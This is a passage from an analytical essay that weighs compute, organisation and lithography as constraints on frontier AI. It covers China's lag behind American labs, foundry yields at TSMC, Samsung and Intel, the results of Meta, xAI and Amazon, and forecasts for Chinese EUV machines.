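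The rest is mostly Chinese hardware. Hart writes that DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. That would be half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei's own site at Horinger, in the same region, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) calculate from satellite images that it has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and they expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. China's flagship sites do not yet come close to matching the largest American training runs, though CSIS may be right that China could gather enough chips in one place to do so.

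Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, forecasts that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. By the arithmetic in the table, a gap that large would cut their efficiency advantage to less than twofold. The result will take time to appear, because much of the training for models released in early 2027 will have happened before the rules changed. It will also be hard to interpret, because labs that lose chips and access to Claude's answers in the same month cannot show which loss hurt them more. Washington may also not keep the rules in place long enough for anyone to find out. Rhodium Group (2026), in *Recursive Self-Denial*, considers a middle path between strict enforcement and a deal with Beijing more likely than either.

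### Whether a short lag means that compute matters little

The simplest reading of a three-month lag is that compute is overrated. If Moonshot can match a three-month-old Claude on a fraction of the budget, an extra billion dollars of chips gives Anthropic a lead of only a few weeks. Amazon's Ergo also supports this reading. Amazon is one of the biggest spenders on data centres, yet Ergo was 175 days behind the frontier at release, nearly three times as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro had been. However, Amazon rents most of its chips to others and may have given Ergo's developers rather few.

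Compute-poor labs may instead stay close because they can follow the leaders. Two of Epoch AI's three routes, copying and distillation, work only if somebody else has already built something better. On this view, a short lag shows that following takes few resources, but not how many it takes to lead. If every compute-rich lab stopped work tomorrow, the followers would catch up within months and then slow down, because they would have to make their own discoveries.

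The two readings differ on whether a lab with little compute should ever take the lead. If compute mattered little, some of the many capable labs with small budgets should have led by now, at least for a few weeks. Kimi K3.1 Pro came close in October, but one closed model was still ahead of it. The order of events also suggests that these labs depend on the leaders' work. OpenAI showed that reasoning models worked, and DeepSeek and others followed within months. The dependence is only partial, since DeepSeek developed MLA and GRPO itself. It is also hard to trace. Some researchers check whether one model's output contains words that another model uses unusually often, and this evidence suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on the output of OpenAI's models to that of Google's. But Epoch AI has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's.

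Goujon and colleagues report that people who run Chinese labs complain of having too little compute. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Zhipu, said in early 2026 that "the truth may be that the gap" with American AI "is actually widening". An executive who wants chips or state support has reason to sound worried, just as Huang has reason to say that China already has enough. But Tang's remark also reflected badly on his own company's products, which makes it a little more credible.

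Compute may also affect where researchers choose to work. Dan Wang, who puts the American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, writes that Chinese researchers move to the United States partly because they get far more compute there. If he is right, a chip shortage both limits the experiments a Chinese lab can run and leads some of its researchers to leave.

Dependence on the leading labs explains the evidence better, though unrecorded Nvidia chips probably also account for part of the short lag. Compute is a weak constraint on a lab that is content to be half a year behind, as long as it can buy access to stronger models and their methods leak, but a much stronger constraint on a lab that wants to be first. How strong depends partly on what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each achieve with similar amounts of compute.

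## What different organisations achieve with the same inputs

According to the organisational argument, companies with similar machines, money and people will get very different results. If compute alone decided who leads in AI, companies with equal amounts of it would build equally good models. The closest comparison is chipmaking, where TSMC, Samsung and Intel all buy their EUV machines from ASML.

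### TSMC, Samsung and Intel

Intel, TSMC and Samsung reached the latest generation of chips at nearly the same time. Intel began making PC processors on its 18A process in the second half of 2025, according to 凤凰网's *英特尔CEO确认：Intel 18A良品率已提升至70% 符合全新制程爬坡阶段预期* (2026). TSMC's managers said on their October 2026 earnings call that its 2 nm process entered volume production in the last quarter of 2025. Samsung put its first 2 nm chip into phones it released in early 2026, according to 鲍's *三星电子2纳米良率接近60%，剑指台积电力争科技巨头订单*. The companies differ much more in yield and in outside customers.

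| | TSMC | Samsung | Intel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | N2 | SF2 | 18A |
| Volume production | Late 2025 | By early 2026 | Second half of 2025 |
| Latest reported yield | "Good", no figure | Nearly 60% (September 2026) | 70% (November 2026) |
| Outside customers | Reportedly full until 2028 | Tesla from 2027 | First deals in 2026 |

Samsung's yield was about 30% in mid-2025 and passed 50% by January 2026, according to industry insiders cited by 鲍. The 70% figure for Intel comes from its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan (Shilov, 2026, *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*). Tan said the yield had been very poor when he took over in 2025.

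These figures are imprecise, since Tan did not say whether he was counting chips that pass basic electrical tests, are fast enough, or can be sold. Four months earlier, TechNews' *AMD 也下單？* (2026) reported a market rumour of 85% for the same process.

The same defect density also ruins a larger share of large dies than of small ones, as it does for Huawei. If the reported figures are for 100-square-millimetre dies, the yield of a die eight times as large is the smaller die's yield raised to the eighth power.

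| Yield of a 100 mm² die | Yield of an 800 mm² die |
|---|---|
| 60% | 2% |
| 70% | 6% |
| 90% | 43% |

Designers can save many large dies by switching off the faulty parts, so real AI chips have higher yields than this. But a yield gap of ten percentage points on a small chip could still become a threefold gap on a large one. This helps explain why customers hesitate to leave TSMC even when it has no capacity for them. Amazon and Google are reportedly considering Samsung because TSMC is short of 2 nm capacity, and Lee (2026), in *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key*, says their decision depends on yield. TSMC charges about $30,000 for a 2 nm wafer, 50% more than for a 3 nm one, and gives no discounts, even to its largest customers.

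Intel has mostly made chips for itself. In November 2026 Tan announced what he called the first outside customer for 18A. *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (Stan, 2026) reports that the customer will use an improved version called 18A-P. Intel did not name the customer or explain how the deal differs from one that the Japanese firm Socionext announced in August.

Tesla's AI5 chip may allow a more direct comparison, because both TSMC and Samsung will make it. Tesla finished the version for Samsung several months after the one for TSMC, according to Shilov's *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry* (2026), but that delay may have more to do with Tesla's engineers than with Samsung's. The yields would be more informative, if Tesla published them. Samsung's new plant in Taylor, Texas, has to deliver the chips on time, and Liang (2026), in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp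 faces no room for error*, thinks possible orders from Broadcom also depend on how well that plant runs.

Samsung offers some of the best evidence that organisation can limit chip supply. Sherri Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung Foundry nears full utilization, but 2nm yields remain a hurdle* that Samsung's contract business ran well below capacity for a long time and only approached full use in the second half of 2026. If the idle lines included EUV machines, another machine would not have raised Samsung's output, while a better yield would have won it customers. Samsung then doubled its 2 nm yield in little more than a year, which doubles the number of working chips from the same machines.

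The effect on world supply is much smaller, because Samsung's share of the contract market is less than a tenth of TSMC's. TSMC also has less to gain. If its yield on a chip is already 85%, raising it to 90% produces only 6% more chips. Better organisation could help Samsung or Intel a great deal and still leave the world short of 2 nm chips for years.

TSMC is short of factory space and equipment. In October Wei, its chief executive, said the company was discussing whether it could use capacity at Musk's Terafab. He was open to different terms as long as TSMC ran the plant. Such a deal would give TSMC more factory space and Terafab the know-how it lacks.

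### Intel's early purchase of High-NA machines

Intel also tried to get ahead of other chipmakers by buying the best lithography machine first. ASML shipped it the first High-NA machine in December 2023. *Intel опередила TSMC на несколько лет* (MPAK, 2026) puts Intel several years ahead of TSMC in adopting the technology. *TSMC, ASML's 2031 photomask target puts High NA EUV suppliers* (Derek Huang, 2026) reports that TSMC will not use it in volume production until 2030.

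Wei told shareholders in June 2026 that TSMC had bought High-NA EUV equipment but was keeping it out of production because of the cost (CNA, *魏哲家：台積有買High-NA EUV 暫未量產因成本高*, 2026). He was answering a shareholder who feared that TSMC was repeating Intel's mistake. In the 2010s Intel relied on multipatterning for its 10 nm process, which ran years late, while TSMC moved to EUV and overtook it. Wei said in October that adopting High-NA after its competitors would not put TSMC at a disadvantage. Samsung is also moving more slowly than Intel, which Chen (2026), in *Samsung keeps High-NA EUV rollout cautious as foundry profitability remains the focus*, attributes more to doubts about the financial return than to doubts about yield.

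So far TSMC has stayed ahead with the older machines, which suggests that lack of access to the newest one did not hold its rivals back. The result could still change, because Intel bought High-NA mainly for its next node, 14A, which it plans to bring into volume production after 2027. Intel's finance chief says in Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected* that defects on 14A are falling faster than on any Intel process since 22 nm. If 14A succeeds, it will be hard to separate the effect of the machine from that of Intel's recovery as an organisation.

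The three companies also have very different amounts of money. TSMC's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was about $27 billion, and it put $13.8 billion into new capacity. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) reports record net profit even though the costly start of 2 nm production reduced the margin. *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Intel's manufacturing arm lost $1.9 billion despite cutting the cost of 18A by 40%. Intel also came late to making chips for other companies, some of which compete with it. TSMC's engineers learn faster because they process more wafers. These advantages partly result from good organisation in the past, but a rival that became equally well organised tomorrow would still not have them.

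### Meta, xAI and Amazon

*From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, spring 2026) counted only five companies that had been able to spend the billions of dollars a leading model costs. It judged that OpenAI and Anthropic were getting good value for the money, while Google, Meta and xAI were not. Amazon was not among the five, but it has since released a model of its own.

| Developer | Compute or spending in 2026 | Result late in 2026 | Other possible explanations |
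|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2–2.5 GW in March | Claude Fable 5.2 among the leaders | – |
| OpenAI | 2–2.5 GW in March | GPT-6.2 Astra among the leaders | – |
| Google | About $180 billion of capital spending | Gemini 4 among the leaders | Chips also serve search and cloud customers |
| Meta | At least $115 billion planned | Muse Wonder well behind | New lab; chips also serve advertising and social networks |
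| xAI | Two giant data centres | Grok 4.8 behind Claude Opus 5.5 | Founded only in 2023; rents out chips |
| Amazon | About $200 billion planned | Ergo well behind | Rents out most of its chips; chose a cheap model |

Judgements about how well an AI company is run can go out of date quickly, as Google's case shows. According to Second Thoughts, Google had almost as much AI chip capacity as Microsoft and Amazon combined, yet fewer than 1% of respondents to an informal survey preferred Gemini for coding. Several of Google DeepMind's own engineers reportedly threatened to leave if they had to give up Claude. Artificial Analysis titled its October review of a new Google model *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. A company as large as Google is unlikely to have reorganised itself thoroughly enough in the intervening five months to explain the change, so its rank at any one moment is weak evidence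 of how well it is run.

Meta is a better case for the organisational argument because its trouble has lasted longer. Its Llama 4 models disappointed developers in April 2025, and it postponed the largest one. That June it paid about $14 billion for a stake in the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. It also offered some researchers very high pay. Dylan Patel estimates that in 2026 alone Meta was adding as much data-centre capacity as it had in 2022 for Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and AI combined.

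In October 2026, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gave Muse Wonder 44 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from a Chinese lab with far less money than Meta, had also scored well above Muse Wonder. Artificial Analysis did not score the stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, so 44 understates what Meta can do. Meta claimed the best results of any model on some tests of AI agents, which suggests that the full version is considerably closer to the leaders.

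Second Thoughts blames dysfunction and changes of leadership at Meta. That fits the evidence, but Meta also largely started again in mid-2025, and 16 months may be too little time to judge a new lab. Meta uses much of its computing power to choose posts and advertisements, where AI has already paid off. It also has good reason to make its models cheap to run, because it gives them to billions of people for free. Its small model, Muse Ember, scores eight points lower than Muse Wonder at about a fiftieth of the cost per task.

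xAI has been excellent at one part of the work and much weaker at another. It built its first Colossus data centre faster than almost anyone thought possible, and then could not make full use of it. Second Thoughts reports that staff kept leaving xAI, and that the company was handing Colossus 1 over to Anthropic. In November 2026 Musk called Grok 4.8 "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026), and predicted that Grok 5 would pass it within two or three months.

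xAI built a data centre very quickly but did not show the same skill at training models. This suggests that organisational capacity is specific to the kind of work, and that skill at one layer of the industrial stack may be little help at the next.

Anthropic was willing to pay for the Colossus 1 chips that xAI preferred to give up, which indicates that extra chips were worth more to Anthropic, though xAI may just have found renting them out more profitable than research. Because chips can change hands, the world loses less from a badly run lab than from a badly run fab. If xAI wastes its chips, Anthropic can rent them within months. Nobody could rent Samsung's fabs and run them with TSMC's engineers, at least before Wei began to talk about doing something similar at Terafab.

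Amazon's Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Claude Opus 5.5. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo did this at a tenth of the cost. If failures were independent, a customer could try every task twice with Ergo and complete 88% of them for a fifth of the price of Opus. In practice, the same hard tasks would tend to fail both times, but Ergo would still be the better purchase for many customers. Amazon also profits from renting chips to Anthropic, in which it is a large investor, so it has less need than Meta to build the best model itself.

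Among the companies trying to build the best model, OpenAI and Anthropic had about the same compute in early 2026 and got about the same results. Compute can explain that similarity, but it cannot explain Meta's results and only partly explains xAI's. Second Thoughts suggests that early success at OpenAI and Anthropic attracted investors, customers and talented staff, who brought more success. On this account, Meta is struggling partly because it fell behind, and hiring a few stars does not quickly reverse that.

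### The contest for Google's chips

Google's sale of TPUs to Anthropic in 2025 left Google short of chips. In Dylan Patel's reconstruction, orders for TPUs rose several times within six weeks in the third quarter, so suddenly that Google had to explain the increase to TSMC. Much of the increase was for Anthropic. Patel says the two main people on Anthropic's compute team, both formerly at Google, saw the shortage coming before Google's executives did. Researchers at Google DeepMind thought the sale was insane, but Google's cloud business, which exists to sell computing capacity, disagreed.

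Then a new image generator, Nano Banana, and the Gemini 3 model brought Google a rush of users. Patel estimates that Gemini's annualized revenue rose from almost nothing early in the year to $5 billion in the fourth quarter. Google asked TSMC for more chips for itself only after this growth. It has since bought an energy company, paid deposits on turbines and bought a lot of land with power.

Anthropic itself misjudged the next round. Its caution about large commitments led it to buy compute late, while OpenAI had made deals with almost anyone who would build data centres, including a SoftBank energy company that had never built one. Second Thoughts describes frequent outages at Anthropic, tighter limits on customers, and botched attempts to save compute that temporarily made its programming tool, Claude Code, worse.

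In March, Patel still expected Anthropic to reach five or six gigawatts by the end of the year, only a little less than OpenAI. If so, Anthropic's caution mainly made its compute more expensive. Some labs paid about 20% more for H100s on late contracts than on early ones. A 20% premium on a gigawatt that normally rents for $10 billion a year would be $2 billion a year.

Foresight can be the binding constraint for one lab over a year, as in Patel's story, where the lab that ordered first got what it wanted. But the industry as a whole was limited by chips over that year. More foresight at Google in mid-2025 would mainly have changed who received the chips, because TSMC's factories for 2026 were already built or under construction. To increase the total, TSMC and the memory makers would have had to foresee the demand by about 2022 or 2023, before they decided how many fabs to build.

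Foresight is also hard to separate from a willingness to take risks. Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was predicting AI systems that would earn trillions of dollars within a few years, but was buying compute as if he doubted it. Amodei may have believed the forecast but been unwilling to stake the company on it. Nvidia took more of that risk by placing large orders with TSMC that it could not cancel, well before Google and Amazon did. Meanwhile, delays to Google's and Amazon's own chips made TSMC less sure of them.

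Luck also makes it harder to judge an organisation's foresight. In late 2025 investors sold shares in Oracle and CoreWeave because they doubted that OpenAI could pay for what it had ordered. If AI revenue had stalled, people would now praise Anthropic's prudence and call OpenAI reckless. Anthropic was ahead of Google in 2025 and behind OpenAI a few months later, under much the same leadership, so its foresight in one round did not predict its foresight in the next.

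TSMC is trying to improve its demand forecasts. Its managers said in October that it now plans capacity with its customers' customers and sends teams to American data-centre sites to check on construction and power. That should help it avoid both shortages and empty fabs, though it can learn little about demand in 2030 from visiting building sites.

### Europe and the Gulf

Europe has many of the inputs to frontier AI but no company among the leaders. *Europe's second chance on AI* (Candelon, Evgeniou and Ramge, 2026) reports that the European Union accounts for 22% of citations of AI research, compared with 17% for the United States, and produces 2.2 million science and engineering graduates a year, compared with 1.4 million in the United States. Europe also has ASML, which makes chipmaking equipment. Candelon et al., like INSEAD Knowledge, attribute Europe's lack of a leading company to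 a lack of capacity to commercialise ideas.

Finance is the rival explanation with the strongest quantitative support. Investors put about $68 billion of venture capital into American AI companies in 2023 and $8 billion into those in the EU. *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) argues that the frontier requires more capital, energy and research than Europe can supply. It cites an estimate that a European stack independent of foreign suppliers would cost $300 billion and take a decade to build.

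That sum comes to $30 billion a year, only about 7% of what the EU already spends on research and development. But it would not be enough to reach the frontier when four American companies are investing some $600 billion in a single year. The EU has earmarked €20 billion for AI "gigafactories", which would pay for roughly half a gigawatt of capacity by Dylan Patel's cost estimate. OpenAI and Anthropic each had at least four times that capacity in March 2026.

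Europe has the savings. Mario Draghi's *The future of European competitiveness* (2024) put household savings in 2022 at €1,390 billion in the EU and €840 billion in the United States. Europe is short of people and institutions that will quickly put very large amounts of these savings into a risky company. Whether this is a lack of finance or a lack of organisation depends partly on definitions, which weakens any claim that the European case supports one explanation and rules out the other.

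Energy prices explain less. Draghi found that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. But even tripling the price would only raise the cost of running an H100 from $1.40 to about $1.60 an hour. Slow grid connections could do more harm than high prices.

Regulation probably explains little of the original gap. The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, when the American labs were already ahead, and it also applies to foreign companies that sell their models in Europe. Older rules on data and employment may burden European companies more than foreign ones. Market size is a more plausible handicap, because a European start-up has to deal with many languages and legal systems to reach as many customers at home as an American one. ASML overcame this handicap by selling almost everything abroad, and AI models are easier to export than lithography machines.

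ASML coordinates thousands of suppliers, which also suggests that Europe is not generally bad at organising. But its success took many years of research, while OpenAI and Anthropic had to commit tens of billions of dollars within a few years. Europe may be good at long research projects and poor at committing that much money quickly. It also has people who can do frontier research, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but an American company supplied the compute and the money.

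The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have enormous state funds and cheap energy, but few AI researchers of their own and no advanced chip industry. An institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, one of the best open models of 2023, but the leading labs have since moved far ahead. If money and energy were the scarce inputs, we would expect the two countries' labs to be among the leaders.

Limited access to chips is the obvious alternative explanation. The United States restricted chip exports to the Gulf from 2023, and in November 2025 it allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each. At 2.8 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, each licence covered about a tenth of a gigawatt, less than a twentieth of what OpenAI had a few months later.

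The Gulf states have also chosen to invest in American labs and to house the labs' computers. G42 is building a gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and Oracle will operate. Such deals add compute in the Gulf but don't show whether a Gulf lab could use it well. A fair test would need a local lab with a gigawatt of its own and several years to learn.

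## Whether China can build its own lithography machines

The lithography and organisational answers lead to different predictions about China. If EUV machines are too hard for anyone but ASML to build, China could go without them for decades, however much it spends. If organisational capacity is scarce instead, a well-organised Chinese effort should succeed much sooner. Either way, the effect on China's AI industry will come mostly in the 2030s, because even optimists expect only a few Chinese EUV machines before then.

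### How ASML got there

ASML needed nearly two decades to get from a working EUV prototype to commercial chips. The prototype's date, 2001, comes from ASML, as reported in Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). The other dates in the table come from Low and colleagues.

| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1999 | ASML joins an EUV research consortium |
| 2001 | First working prototype |
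| 2006–2008 | ASML ships demonstration machines |
| 2010 | First full prototype, the NXE:3100 |
| 2017 | First machine for high-volume production ships |
| 2019 | Samsung and TSMC use EUV commercially, at 7 nm |
| 2020 | TSMC uses EUV at 5 nm |

Some of that time went to ideas that failed, such as making the light from xenon instead of tin. ASML also had to manage about 5,100 suppliers, and each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components. Zeiss in optics and Trumpf in lasers already led their fields when the work began. ASML built close ties with its most important suppliers. It bought the light-source maker Cymer in 2013, and it owns 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes EUV optics only for ASML.

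ASML's customers TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in the company to keep its EUV project going through more than a decade without commercial production. TSMC's engineers worked so closely with ASML's that TSMC's EUV director called them "one team".

Nikon and Canon had much of the same expertise. Nikon delivered a DUV machine to fabs for research in 1988, three years before ASML shipped its first commercial one. Sterling's *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* recounts how ASML then pushed both Japanese firms aside by steadily improving its machines' yield and speed over two decades. By 2024 Nikon had 1.3% of the market for immersion machines. Low and colleagues think Nikon and Canon stumbled in EUV at the last step, building a machine that could process wafers reliably enough to be profitable for both its buyer and its maker.

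This history fits the organisational answer fairly well, since good engineers and an early start were not enough. But the market for EUV machines was also very small at first, with tens of machines sold a year, and may not have had room for a second supplier. That would have discouraged Nikon and Canon much more than it discourages the Chinese government, which can pay for a machine that loses money.

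### The restrictions China is responding to

The US government began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep EUV machines out of China, and the Dutch blocked a sale in 2019. The United States greatly broadened its own controls on chipmaking technology in 2022. Later rules also stopped ASML from selling China its best immersion DUV machines and limited which Chinese fabs could buy the others.

These controls left China with a lot of equipment. Low and colleagues report that it imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. Some Chinese fabs can still buy the NXT:1980Di, an immersion machine from 2015 that can print 7 nm chips by multipatterning.

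The MATCH Act, a bipartisan US Senate bill introduced in April 2026, would close that route. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, it would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to SMIC, Huawei, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and the chipmaker Hua Hong. It would also ban servicing of their existing machines and give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt matching rules. The servicing ban could do more immediate harm, because every advanced chip China makes depends on ASML machines. Chinese fabs have prepared for such a ban by using independent engineers and grey-market parts.

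The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Its supporters had attached it to the annual defence bill, which Congress hoped to pass before the end of the year. ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026) reported on December 9 that a vote could come that week. A day earlier, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) quoted Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator who thought the proposal was too broad and might be postponed until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time.

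The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and might end ASML's business in China, as Quell reported in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026).

ASML might lose less than the minister fears. Morningstar estimates that the bill threatens €5 billion to €7 billion of sales in China, but that ASML could replace most of those sales with orders from other customers, according to ABC News. If so, the bill would leave China with fewer machines without much changing the total number worldwide.

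The bill might also help Chinese machine makers. A chipmaker that can buy from ASML has little reason to accept a slower and less accurate domestic machine. Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher affiliated with the Leiden Asia Center, told Sterling that American controls had "successfully created a business case for Chinese lithography". A ban on sales and servicing would probably reduce China's chip output for several years, while giving domestic firms the customers they need to improve.

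### Chinese DUV machines

China's lithography programme is much older than the export controls. The Shanghai firm SMEE dates from 2002, when a state research programme gave it the job of building a DUV machine. It fell well short, and a new programme resumed the work in 2008. SMEE built a prototype for 90 nm chips in 2011 but has sold very few machines since. A Chinese chip executive told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that academics had checked the domestic machines but no chipmaker had dared to use one in a fab.

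CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* argues that Chinese state funding often produces many small, overlapping projects, and that local governments and firms exaggerate their progress to win recognition from Beijing. These problems mattered more than a lack of money. The paper's example is a machine announced in Hangzhou that draws circuits with a beam of electrons. Chinese media presented it as a way round the export controls, but it draws point by point, so it is far too slow for mass production. In March 2026, leaders of the Chinese chip industry called the country's equipment makers "small, fragmented, and weak" and asked for national consolidation.

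Progress has been faster since Huawei became involved. Yuliangsheng, a start-up affiliated with a Huawei-backed equipment maker, was founded in 2022. By September 2025 SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's immersion machine for 28 nm chips. SMEE had not brought such a machine to market in more than two decades. A state-owned company called Aishengna has since taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. In July 2026 Potkin reported in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* that Aishengna had begun "mass producing" immersion machines.

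Aishengna planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025. Even at 20 a year, Aishengna would need nine years to make as many machines as China imported between 2021 and 2024.

The quality of the machines is harder to judge. Aishengna's machine can reportedly reach 7 nm by multipatterning, but its makers have not published its speed or its overlay error, which matters especially for multipatterning. ASML's best immersion machine processes 330 wafers an hour with an overlay error of 2.5 nm. The first Aishengna machines were due to go to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT for testing, not for large-scale production.

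Many of the critical parts also come from Japan, and Tom's Hardware reports that delays at suppliers held output to five machines. China could therefore have a domestic machine and still be vulnerable to Japanese export controls on the parts.

Chinese firms supplied more than 40% of the etching and deposition equipment that Chinese fabs bought in 2025 and 25% of the measuring equipment, but only 18% of the lithography equipment, most of it for older chips and packaging. One Chinese company, Naura, became the world's fifth-largest maker of chip equipment. China can therefore organise the production of complicated machines, but it finds lithography harder than the other kinds. This suggests that the bottleneck is lithography itself rather than a general lack of organisation.

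Yuliangsheng's quick progress suggests the opposite, although better organisation is only one explanation for it. The company also reportedly has former Huawei engineers, plenty of imported ASML machines to study, and customers who worry about losing their foreign supplier. SMEE had few of these advantages for most of its history.

### The EUV project in Shenzhen

The best account of China's EUV programme is a December 2025 Reuters investigation based on anonymous sources. The sources said that a government laboratory in Shenzhen finished a prototype in early 2025, and that it produced EUV light but had not made a working chip by the time of the report. The prototype fills almost a whole factory floor, whereas ASML's most advanced machines are about the size of a school bus.

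Former ASML engineers, many of them Chinese-born and recently retired, built it by copying ASML's design. One recruit received a generous signing bonus and an identity card with a false name, then recognised former colleagues who were also working under aliases. Government documents show that signing bonuses for chip experts working abroad started at $420,000 to $700,000. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from lithography machines while a camera films each desk, and those who succeed get a bonus. Huawei coordinates a network of companies and institutes involving thousands of engineers.

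The project thus has strong state backing, experienced people and a capable coordinator. Two of Reuters' sources thought it would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans, which suggests that talent is at least as important as organisation. Seven industry experts surveyed in 2021 also emphasised talent, rating skilled people about as important to China's equipment makers as investment, access to blueprints and access to foreign machines combined.

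The project lacks its own supply chain. The team took parts from old ASML machines, bought others second-hand through intermediaries, and used restricted components from Nikon and Canon. These sources can supply one prototype but not a hundred machines. Optics are the worst problem, because nobody in China can yet match the mirrors Zeiss makes for ASML.

Chinese light sources are also much weaker than ASML's, which produce roughly 600 watts. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts with a different method. Another group, led by Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, converts 3.42% of its laser's energy into EUV light. A commercial machine needs about 5.5%.

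In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source of about 15 watts, a fortieth of the power of ASML's. Li's *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (2026) reports the company's claim that 90% of the components are domestic. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) also reports company figures of a 1,000-watt laser and more than 100 hours of continuous operation, though the machine on display may have been a different model. If a 1,000-watt laser yields 15 watts, matching ASML's 600 watts at the same efficiency would take a 40,000-watt laser. A hundred hours is about four days, while a fab that keeps a machine busy 90% of the time runs it for nearly 7,900 hours a year.

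Langdao's source is less powerful than the Harbin one, but its use of domestic parts may matter more in the long run. Staff at the exhibition expected mass production in three to five years, though a light source is only one part of a lithography machine.

### From making light to making chips at scale

Announcements about Chinese EUV often conflate three achievements that ASML reached years apart. A laboratory can produce EUV light without being able to focus it accurately on a wafer. A machine that prints one working chip may be too slow or unreliable for a fab to use, and a company that can build one good machine may not be able to build fifty.

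Esol, a Korean company that makes EUV sources for inspection equipment, illustrates the gap between the first two. It has produced EUV light and printed a pattern, but Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, said in Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026) that this has "little significance for commercial chip production". He suspects that China publicises its prototypes partly to persuade Washington that export controls are pointless.

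Suppose, as a rough estimate, that an ASML machine spends half of its 16 seconds per wafer on exposure and half on moving and measuring. A weaker light source would lengthen the exposure proportionately and leave the rest unchanged.

| Source power | Time per wafer | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 600 watts (ASML) | 16 seconds | 225 |
| 100 watts (Harbin) | 56 seconds | 64 |
| 15 watts (Langdao) | about 5½ minutes | 11 |

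A machine with Langdao's source could print test chips but would be almost useless for production. One with a steady 100-watt source would be slow but usable, at least for a government that did not mind the cost. Dylan Patel estimates that even the world's present EUV machines process only 75 wafers an hour. But the table assumes mirrors and stages as good as ASML's, and optics are probably a greater obstacle than source power.

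Reliability takes longer to achieve because engineers can learn about it only by running many wafers. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that China will have made "meaningful progress" when its light source is powerful and reliable enough and does not contaminate the machine too much. He has no doubt that China can do this eventually. Dylan Patel calls the next stage "production hell" and says ASML spent five to seven years on it after its machines worked in the laboratory.

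Even a few good machines would be valuable. At Patel's rate of three and a half machines per gigawatt, ten machines as fast as today's could make the chips for nearly three gigawatts of AI capacity a year, more than OpenAI had in March 2026. China would still be far behind the world's total, but it could supply one or two frontier labs.

### A forecast from ASML's history

Low and colleagues published the most detailed forecast in June 2026, for The Substrate and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They expect Chinese DUV machines that can make 7 nm chips to enter large-scale commercial use in the mid-2030s, and EUV machines that can make chips at 5 nm or below to do so in the late 2030s. These dates are starting points that should be adjusted in light of other evidence.

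They measure how long the industry or ASML took to get from one stage of development to a later one, then add that time to a comparable point in China's effort. They do this once starting from the beginning of the whole industry's work on the technology, and once starting from the most similar ASML machine.

| Milestone | Starting point in China | Years added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV, whole industry | SMEE's founding, 2002 | 30 | 2032 |
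| DUV, whole industry | SMEE's first machine of an older DUV type, 2011 | 27 | 2038 |
| DUV, similar machine | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 8–11 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV, whole industry | Made in China 2025 plan, 2015 | 23 | 2038 |
| EUV, whole industry | Huawei's serious involvement, 2021 | 23 | 2044 |
| EUV, similar machine | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 12–14 | 2037–2039 |

Low and colleagues judge that the EUV prototype in Shenzhen is comparable to the demonstration machines ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. TSMC began making 5 nm chips with EUV 12 to 14 years after those shipments. The same interval from 2025 would put Chinese production of such chips in 2037 to 2039.

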